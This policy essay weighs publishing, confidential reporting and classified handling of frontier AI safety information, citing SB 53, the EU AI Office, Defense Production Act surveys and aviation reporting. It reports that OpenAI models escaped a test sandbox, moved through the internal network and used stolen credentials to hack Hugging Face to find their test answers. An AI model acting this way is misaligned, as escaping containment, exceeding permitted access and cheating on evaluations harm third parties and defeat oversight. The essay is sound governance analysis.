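Suppose that in early April a company planned to start a training run above the threshold in September. It would have to email the Bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice had to cover the next six months. The Bureau would then send detailed questions about the run, the protection of the weights, red-team results and other safety or security concerns, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers, and the Bureau could keep sending them back until they were complete. The company would have seven days to answer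 any requests for clarification but could ask for more time. If the Bureau sent its questions promptly, it could learn how the company planned to protect the run about three months before training began.

Later notices would be due in July, October and January. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The Bureau estimated that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year and that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is a small burden for companies that can afford training on this scale, though each company's share would be larger if fewer reported.

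Security was a more serious problem. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but the proposal did not describe a storage system. Companies would send their quarterly notices by email, and even a short notice would reveal that the company planned a very large training run or cluster. The detailed answers would follow in whatever form the Bureau prescribed.

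The Bureau also invited comments on the thresholds. On behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, gives several reasons to distrust such thresholds: developers can arrange their training to stay below them, more efficient methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and additional training that takes little compute can change what a finished model can do.

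These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger. They are weaker objections to a rule about planned training runs, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it knows what the model can do. De Mooy accepts compute as a first screen if officials combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and update the criteria.

### What the Bureau collected and what the public learned

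The Bureau confirmed in its proposal that it had used the survey to collect the kinds of information the order required. It did not disclose how many companies answered, what they reported or whether any agency had acted on the answers.

The Bureau's published estimate was that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is surprisingly wide, given that the Bureau had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. The companies' answers may have been vague, or the Bureau may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing them.

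The Bureau also stated that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use. It cited a public analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside the companies, rather than its own survey. If this was right, few existing models would have qualified, so the survey must have collected mostly information about plans, security measures and clusters.

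President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Bureau appears never to have finished it, so companies probably never filed a quarterly report. The revocation did not make the survey answers public, because the confidentiality clause is in the Act, not the order.

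A rival state could have learned from these reports only through a leak, a hack or a spy. The risk was real because one agency would have held the training plans, cluster locations and security measures of up to 15 companies, and hackers have broken into government databases before. But this objection differs from the one against disclosure mandates, which make information public. The government could have reduced the risk by storing the reports more securely or asking for less detail.

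The secrecy also prevented outsiders from judging whether the reports were useful. The answers might have led officials to a company whose weights were badly protected, or the Bureau might have filed them away unread. The Bureau could have published the number of companies that answered and how often it asked for corrections. A foreign intelligence service would have learned very little from these figures, and the public would have had some idea of whether officials were using the reports.

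### The Act since the revocation

A future president could order another survey without new legislation, as long as the Act stays in force. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and its recent extensions have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains.

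A temporary spending law seems to have extended the Defense Production Act again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill text (2026) would extend the Act, apparently to 11 December 2026, the date in the neighboring provisions. The President signed the spending law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production, so his administration evidently considers it still in force.

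A separate bill would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the Act lapses, the survey power might not end immediately, because section 4555 grants it for as long as the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

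President Trump's Executive Order 14409 does not use this power. De Mooy argues that officials would have to invoke the Defense Production Act to force companies to hand over their models for testing. Even then, Section 4555 might not be enough. It lets the President inspect a company's "property", which could arguably include a model, but a month of government testing goes well beyond an ordinary inspection of records. Officials can also pressure developers in other ways. De Mooy reports that in the summer of 2026 the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

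Under Biden's executive order, the thresholds and reporting topics were public and only companies' answers were confidential, so a company could work out before training whether it would have to report. Under Trump's order, the government also classifies the threshold, so a company can't work this out. De Mooy argues that officials could publish the threshold and keep their test methods classified, as export control rules did for decades with encryption bit lengths.

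## The case for publishing by default

Companies sent their Defense Production Act reports to a single bureau, and nobody outside the government could tell whether officials used them. Supporters of publication want to avoid that outcome. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents their case most fully. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after vetoing an earlier, stricter AI bill. SB 53 was intended to put its recommendations into law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

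Supporters of publishing by default argue that developers hold most of the evidence about their models' risks, and officials cannot check all of it alone. If developers publish the evidence, other people can help check it, and regulators and employees can hold companies to their promises.

### Evidence that only developers hold

Bommasani and colleagues start with the tobacco industry. In 1954 a study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually forced disclosure of the evidence, and a 1998 settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar pattern at ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company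 publicly called such projections speculative. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives.

The tobacco case supports publication only up to a point. Independent studies linking smoking to cancer were already public in the 1950s, and the companies still confused people. Bommasani and colleagues accept this and conclude that someone independent must also verify what companies publish. A supporter of confidential reporting could reply that a health regulator with the power to demand the companies' files might have done just as well as publication.

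AI developers disclosed little when the report came out. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduced those risks.

This lack of evidence makes it hard to write good laws. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had already described the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

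Some contributors to the Carnegie report now work for organizations affected by SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports.

### More people to check the claims

Bommasani and colleagues argue against giving all this evidence only to officials, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology. They also see three advantages in testing by outsiders: thousands of people are willing to do it, they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they don't depend on the developer for money.

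If a developer published a claim that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, and described how it tested them, an academic could try attacks the developer left out. A rival developer could try the same attacks on its own model, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. An insurer could compare the claim with those of other developers before setting a price for cover. A journalist could compare it with the developer's report from the previous year. An allied government without its own testing body could ask questions before its agencies bought the model.

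Some outside safety research requires access to the models as well as to documents. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access to the model. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testing.

CSET also proposes that developers publish the specification that defines how a model should behave. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether strange behavior is a fault or a design choice. CSET adds that the public should know who has access to the most advanced capabilities, especially in hacking and military strategy, because a few people could use them to gain power.

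Publication could also change how companies compete. If every developer's safety measures are public and independently verified, a company that does less than its rivals will be easy to spot. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to create a "race to the top". That seems plausible where customers care about safety, as banks and hospitals probably do, but less so where they choose mainly on price or speed.

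### Promises that employees and regulators can cite

Current and former employees of AI companies argued in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Those protections may not cover an employee who reports that a company skipped a safety test, because skipping it may not break any law. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an employee can show which paragraph the company violated.

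Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for violating SB 53's transparency rules, but whistleblowers have their own right to sue, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. This protection covers fewer people than the bill's supporters wanted. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The July 2025 bill covered employees and contractors, but the final law covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who doesn't work on these risks but notices that the developer has broken a promise would have to rely on other laws.

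### Warnings for defenders

Many of the people who defend computers work for neither an AI company nor a government. Examples include a hospital's IT manager and a volunteer who maintains widely used software and needs to know that models can now find flaws in such code. Neither is likely to have a security clearance, and an official deciding whom to warn may not think of them.

In July 2026, an outside company became involved when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to their test. According to cash.ch's *Kalifornien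 verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face clearly had a use for an earlier published warning, though it is unclear whether one would have helped.

Publication can also spread good practice among developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the others to look for similar problems or admit them.

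Bommasani and colleagues borrow part of their security argument from software. Software security experts distrust "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the people who can fix it before publishing the details. This comparison works well for hacking, because a maintainer can repair the flaw and a hospital can install the update, but less well for biological weapons. A hospital that learns that a model can help someone make a pathogen has no update to install, although public health agencies could still use the warning to prepare.

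### Secrecy and embarrassment

A company that can cite security to withhold a dangerous detail could also use that reason to hide a bad test result, and outsiders reading the document couldn't tell the difference. Officials have a similar opportunity to hide bad results. Since they halted CAISI's publications, the public cannot tell whether its recent assessments were alarming, reassuring or badly done.

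*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) applies this concern to Executive Order 14409. The Director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Even an honest agency can choose a poor test and never find out.

However, the Federation asks for less than full publication. It wants federally funded research centers to review the assessments, cleared agencies to keep the final decision, and the government to publish its criteria for choosing "trusted partners". The centers do not depend on AI developers for money, but several already work with the agencies whose judgments they would review. So they might resist pressure from companies better than pressure from the government.

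### What supporters would keep secret

Supporters of publication still want developers to withhold some information. Bommasani and colleagues treat model weights as valuable assets that developers must protect from theft, and distinguish between releasing weights and being open about risks. They want people who find specific vulnerabilities to warn those who can fix them before telling anyone else. Similarly, a developer could report that its model gives useful help with a dangerous biology laboratory procedure without publishing the procedure. SB 53 lets developers redact such details on public safety grounds.

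Advocates of publishing by default argue that anyone who withholds information should have to justify doing so. The California report suggests two ways to test a justification. If researchers have already demonstrated the same general risk in another model, a developer gains little security by hiding it. If competitors already know a piece of commercial information, publishing it does the company little harm. Developers could share more sensitive commercial information with the government instead of publishing it, provided officials can keep it secure.

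Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers disclosed so little in 2025 that they could publish more without immediately harming security. This was reasonable when average scores were so low, but the argument weakens as developers publish more, because they make the easy disclosures first.

California's legislators accepted only part of the argument. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and the results of the risk assessments for each released model. The final law requires only summaries of both, and keeps the summaries on internal use confidential.

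### Who has used the published documents

Publication is useful only if someone reads the documents, checks them and gets a response. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from a few cases, not a systematic count of readers. It shows that specialists read and compare the documents, but there are fewer signs that anyone acts on what they find.

The clearest case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Within about a week of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group found no sign that OpenAI had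 put the safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

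The Midas Project made its complaint without inside access. If OpenAI had sent both documents only to a regulator, an official would have had to notice the problem. But the group could not settle the question of autonomy, because OpenAI had tested for it internally. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect measures. Outsiders who have only documents will find it much harder to detect a wrong test result than to notice that a company has contradicted itself.

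The public also did not learn whether the complaint had any effect. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Publication had saved officials the work of finding a possible violation, but they still needed the staff and expertise to pursue it.

Other readers have looked closely at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. It also relays Calvin's criticism that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic responded as one would expect to a law that punishes companies for breaking specific promises. Calvin's group is hardly a typical reader, since it was one of SB 53's sponsors. Most customers probably never open these documents,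 but they can benefit if a few specialists do.

The Hugging Face attack led to a much stronger official response, but it fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the attack because it counted a loss of control that damaged property as a critical safety incident, while the final law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

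Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. The suit relies on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet. The case shows that public knowledge of an incident can lead to action, but it gives little support for requiring routine documents, as SB 53 does.

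The California report gives an example of ignored warnings. Researchers had identified basic weaknesses in computer security well before 1988, when a graduate student's program compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers had mostly responded to individual incidents and left the underlying weaknesses in place.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarizes the expert recommendations that Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026. The experts want the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards. They also want independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expanded incident reporting. Singer, Bateman and colleagues likewise call for better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents, and OpenAI now supports a tougher law. SB 53's designers hoped that evidence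 would lead to better rules, and this may be happening, though much of the pressure came from incidents rather than mandatory reports. Independent testers could also examine questions that the Midas Project could not, such as whether a model really lacks long-range autonomy.

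## The case for confidential reports to government

The Midas Project had no access to the private tests behind OpenAI's safety documents. A regulator with the power to demand those tests could have read the results, asked for better tests and told the company to change its safeguards. Supporters of confidential reporting want officials to receive details that are too sensitive to publish. They also expect companies to admit more when the public will not read the reports.

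Egan, Michaels and Withers make the national security case for confidential reports to government in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They point out that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise on advanced AI but lack the security expertise and commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. They expected voluntary sharing with the government to become inadequate as transparency grew more costly for companies, and wanted the White House's science office to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case that happened.

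In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more specific proposal, that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Rival developers would also want this information, which is a reason to give officials more detail than the public.

### The framework of Kolt and colleagues

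*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the idea in some detail. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of his co-authors, so the proposal came partly from inside a company that would have to report. The framework covers near misses and expected risks as well as actual harm. An existing public database held more than 2,000 reports on AI, but they covered only harm that deployed systems had already caused.

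The proposal sorts information into three categories and gives each its own recipients.

| Category | What developers report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Architecture, compute, data and methods for current and upcoming training runs; how people use the model | Government bodies only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities | Government bodies, other participating developers and independent experts |
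| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards and staff screening | Government bodies, other participating developers and independent experts |

Suppose a developer discovers during testing that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. It would report the finding and the test results to officials, participating rivals and outside experts, but would tell only the officials how it had trained the model. The officials would assess the evidence, asking the experts for help in fields they did not know well, and could then propose further tests or new safeguards. Rival developers could check their own models for the same ability and update their safety frameworks, and lawmakers could use the accumulated reports to write better rules.

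Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives reports must be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and remain impartial. They accept that governments would need a lot of time and talent to meet these conditions. They also suggest splitting up the reports so that, for example, a cybersecurity agency would receive only the information about hacking.

Companies would have several reasons to take part. Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports. In a voluntary scheme, companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in installments as long as they reported in good faith. If a law made reporting compulsory, it could shield companies from liability for what they disclosed and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. The shield addresses the concern that companies might test less rigorously if they must hand over their results,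 a concern that also applies to disclosure mandates.

The categories in the table overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the model. In their examples, only officials would learn the locations of data centers, but rivals and outside experts would receive complete incident reports on stolen weights, descriptions of access controls and software patching, and test results on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal this sensitive material from whichever recipient had the weakest security.

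### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a narrower system for reporting AI capabilities that could threaten public safety, modeled on the private warnings used in software security. A developer or outside tester who found such a capability would send the evidence to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies or companies best placed to prepare a defense. In CSET's example, a report of increased hacking ability reaches the Department of Homeland Security by the same route.

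This process requires much less information than Kolt and colleagues' framework. The Department of Homeland Security needs to know what kinds of systems the model can attack and how reliably, but not the model's architecture or training data. The coordinator could also warn hospitals to update a certain product without naming the model that found the flaw.

Researchers who find a software flaw often give the company a deadline, then publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. This works poorly for dangerous AI capabilities that no update can fix. For these, the practical deadline is probably when other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, gain the same capability. Officials cannot know that date in advance, so a coordinator without a fixed deadline could keep postponing a public warning.

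### Honest reporting in aviation

Supporters of confidential reporting often cite aviation as evidence that people report more honestly in private. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

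The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient. NASA still runs the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts read them, sometimes call the sender for more detail, and then remove identifying information. NASA sends back a dated strip from the form as proof that the sender filed a report. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a database of anonymized reports that anyone can search.

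The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. It can still learn of a violation in some other way. Even then, it will not fine a pilot or suspend a license if the pilot:

- sent NASA a report within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently, without committing a crime, causing an accident or showing a lack of competence;
- has not had an FAA violation in the previous five years.

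NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them about errors that the FAA would probably never have discovered. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and have some protection. The reports can't be used to measure how often each kind of error happens, because people choose whether to report.

The system would be hard to copy for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. Thousands of crews could have written an anonymous account of a confused landing, but only OpenAI could have written one of hundreds of AI agents attacking Hugging Face. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it ran. They would remove names only from the copies for rivals and experts, so trusted officials could still see who had reported.

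A waived fine may be enough to reassure a pilot, but an AI developer also has to worry about lawsuits and how customers and investors will react. A broad liability shield would reduce the legal risk, but it could prevent a victim such as Hugging Face from using the developer's own account in court. NASA also cannot punish anyone, whereas the AI Office investigates the same companies that report to it.

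The aviation system protects the identity of the person reporting, but NASA publishes the lessons, so it is a poor precedent for keeping the content of AI reports secret. A system for individual engineers would be a closer match, since they are more numerous than companies and harder to identify. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, but whistleblowers usually report someone else's misconduct, while pilots usually report their own mistakes.

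### The AI Office's requests to developers

The EU has begun asking frontier developers for confidential reports. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the security questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they protected its physical infrastructure. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

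The answers could contain much of the detail that California lets developers leave out of their safety frameworks. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission did not initially name any recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not make clear whether the Chinese companies had received the security questions or only the copyright ones.

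The requests are binding, but not strictly. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company "shall supply the information requested" and risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. However, the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after a second request. For serious violations of the Act, such as inadequate safeguards, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

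Early results partly support the claim that companies are more open in private. Officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before the incidents became public. But the Commission found these voluntary accounts inadequate, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

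Unlike readers of a transparency report, a regulator can demand follow-up information from companies. By 9 November, all the companies that the AI Office had asked about security had replied, and the office was still analyzing their answers. It had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices.

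Virkkunen said that the companies had sent incident reports but that these did not give her a full picture. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Confidentiality may encourage companies to share what they know, but it does not help with incidents they have missed.

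The AI Office may also lack the power to demand answers about these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers who disagree are right, the AI Office may have to rely on the companies to answer voluntarily.

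### When hackers reach the regulator

The main objection to confidential reporting is that a regulator would store many companies' secrets in one place. A foreign intelligence service could then steal the most useful material from one agency instead of having to break into five well-defended companies. The same concern applied to the compute reports that companies sent under the Defense Production Act. Regulators in other fields have already had such breaches.

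The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used an online tool to collect security information from facilities that held dangerous chemicals. A hacker was in the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024. CISA (2024) told the facilities that the hacker might have had access to their chemical surveys, assessments of their weaknesses and site security plans. The tool also held personal information, such as passport numbers, that facilities had submitted so CISA could check people for links to terrorism. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the data.

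The files were encrypted and, according to The Record, CISA said the hacker could not have reached the keys with that type of access. The breach may therefore have exposed nothing readable. But the hacker still got into a system belonging to the agency that advises Americans on cybersecurity, and few government files would have been more useful to a terrorist.

A breach of the European Medicines Agency in 2020 did more visible damage. The agency was reviewing the Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech when hackers accessed the companies' documents on its server. The companies said their own systems had not been breached (Kemp and Hennop, 2020, *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency*). The hackers later leaked some of the agency's files, including confidential emails about its evaluation of vaccines. The agency found that the hackers had altered some of the emails in ways that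 could undermine trust in vaccines.

An attacker could do something similar with stolen AI reports, for example by changing a test score to make a model look more dangerous than it was. The regulator could deny that the document was genuine, but outsiders would have no original to compare it with. A score the developer had already published would be harder to fake.

In October 2026 hackers attacked the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. It publicly confirmed the incident on 19 November, after Politico had reported it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Politico reported that the affected systems included those for staff pay and medical claims. A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly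 available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). There is no public evidence that they reached the AI Office's files.

These cases show that hackers can break into regulators, but not that regulators are easier targets than AI developers. Developers must keep most of this information anyway, so a spy could steal it from them even if no regulator had a copy. The added risk comes from creating another copy and, above all, from storing several companies' secrets together.

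### Collecting less and inspecting on site

The simplest answer to the risk of leaks is to collect less information. A regulator checking whether a developer protects its model weights could require independent experts to try to steal them, and then ask only for the result and the date by which the developer would fix any weaknesses. If this information leaked before then, a spy would learn that the weaknesses existed but not how to exploit them.

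Regulators should also delete information they no longer need. Congress let CISA's chemical security program lapse in July 2023, six months before the breach. CISA could then no longer require facilities to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Site Security Plan (SSP) Revisions*. The old submissions were still in the tool when the hacker broke in. CISA may have kept them because it hoped Congress would renew the program, but the facilities still bore the risk of a breach while the program had no power to enforce its rules.

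The most sensitive documents could stay on the developer's premises. Officials would visit, read the full security plan, question the engineers and leave with a short note of their conclusions. A breach of the regulator would expose only the notes, so a spy who wanted the plan would still have to break into the company. Illinois lets developers impose this kind of arrangement on their auditors.

Officials would need a way to tell whether a company had changed the documents after a visit. They could record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits it. The hash does not reveal what the file says. If an incident happened six months later, officials could recalculate the hash and check that the company was showing them the same document. The hash would not prove that the original document was accurate.

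Inspectors could also check some claims by watching a test. For example, they might ask the company to show that an ordinary employee's account cannot download a model's weights. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself.

On-site inspection would make it harder for officials to compare two companies' plans or to return to a document when new evidence raised a question. The company would know what officials had read, and a small agency might not have enough specialists to visit every developer often. Inspection therefore suits sensitive information that rarely changes, such as security plans. It is too slow for a report of an imminent attack, which officials need to receive and pass on within hours.

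### Regulators that do not act

Even a perfectly secure regulator might do nothing with what it learns. If only officials know about a danger, nobody outside government can press them to respond. Agencies may lack staff or legal authority, or may not want to admit that they missed an earlier warning.

Staffing is a concern at the AI Office. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain found that the office's planned staff and budget appeared inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office was still analyzing its August replies 11 weeks after sending the requests, which could reflect careful work, a shortage of specialists or both.

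A regulator can also come to favor the companies it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for technical knowledge, hope to work for them later, or hear their arguments more often than anyone else's.

Aviation is the best case for confidential reporting, but it also shows the risks. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation criticized Boeing for withholding crucial information and the FAA for weak oversight. The FAA had inspectors, legal powers and decades of experience, and a new AI regulator would start with much less.

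To reduce this danger, Kolt and colleagues propose giving independent experts the reports on risks and safeguards. An expert who had read about a serious problem could at least ask officials why they had not responded. But confidentiality rules might prevent the expert from telling anyone else, and officials who chose the experts could leave out their harshest critics. Egan and colleagues recommend stronger protection for whistleblowers and regular reports to Congress on AI risks. Legislators and judges with access to secret material could provide another check.

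A regulator could also publish figures on its own work, as the Commerce Department did not do for its compute survey. If the regulator disclosed that it had received 20 reports of serious incidents and ordered no changes, journalists and legislators would know to ask why. They would also need to know what rules the officials were applying, and Protect Democracy is suing to find that out in the US.

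## The case for classified handling

Supporters of classified handling doubt that an ordinary regulator can keep secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and the breach of CISA's online tool for chemical plants supports that doubt. The government keeps classified information on separate networks and shows it only to people it has vetted. Secrets still get out, and Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted intelligence documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. But a spy who wants a classified file usually has to recruit an insider or break into a well-defended network, and both are harder than attacking a website.

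### Laboratories as strategic sites

The best-known early version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought the country leading at that point could gain a decisive military advantage. He warned that AI companies had weak defenses against Chinese espionage. In 2024 he considered the theft of training methods a more urgent problem than the theft of model weights, because the most dangerous models did not exist yet and a thief who knew the methods could build them. He wanted companies to vet researchers much more strictly and disconnect their most important data centers from the internet. He also expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work within a few years.

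A year later Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, used the same concern to argue that transparency laws would not be enough. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to legally require developers to disclose their safety tests and precautions. Arnold is a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, so one might not expect him to support more of it. He supports disclosure but compares the leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, which no government would protect with disclosure rules alone.

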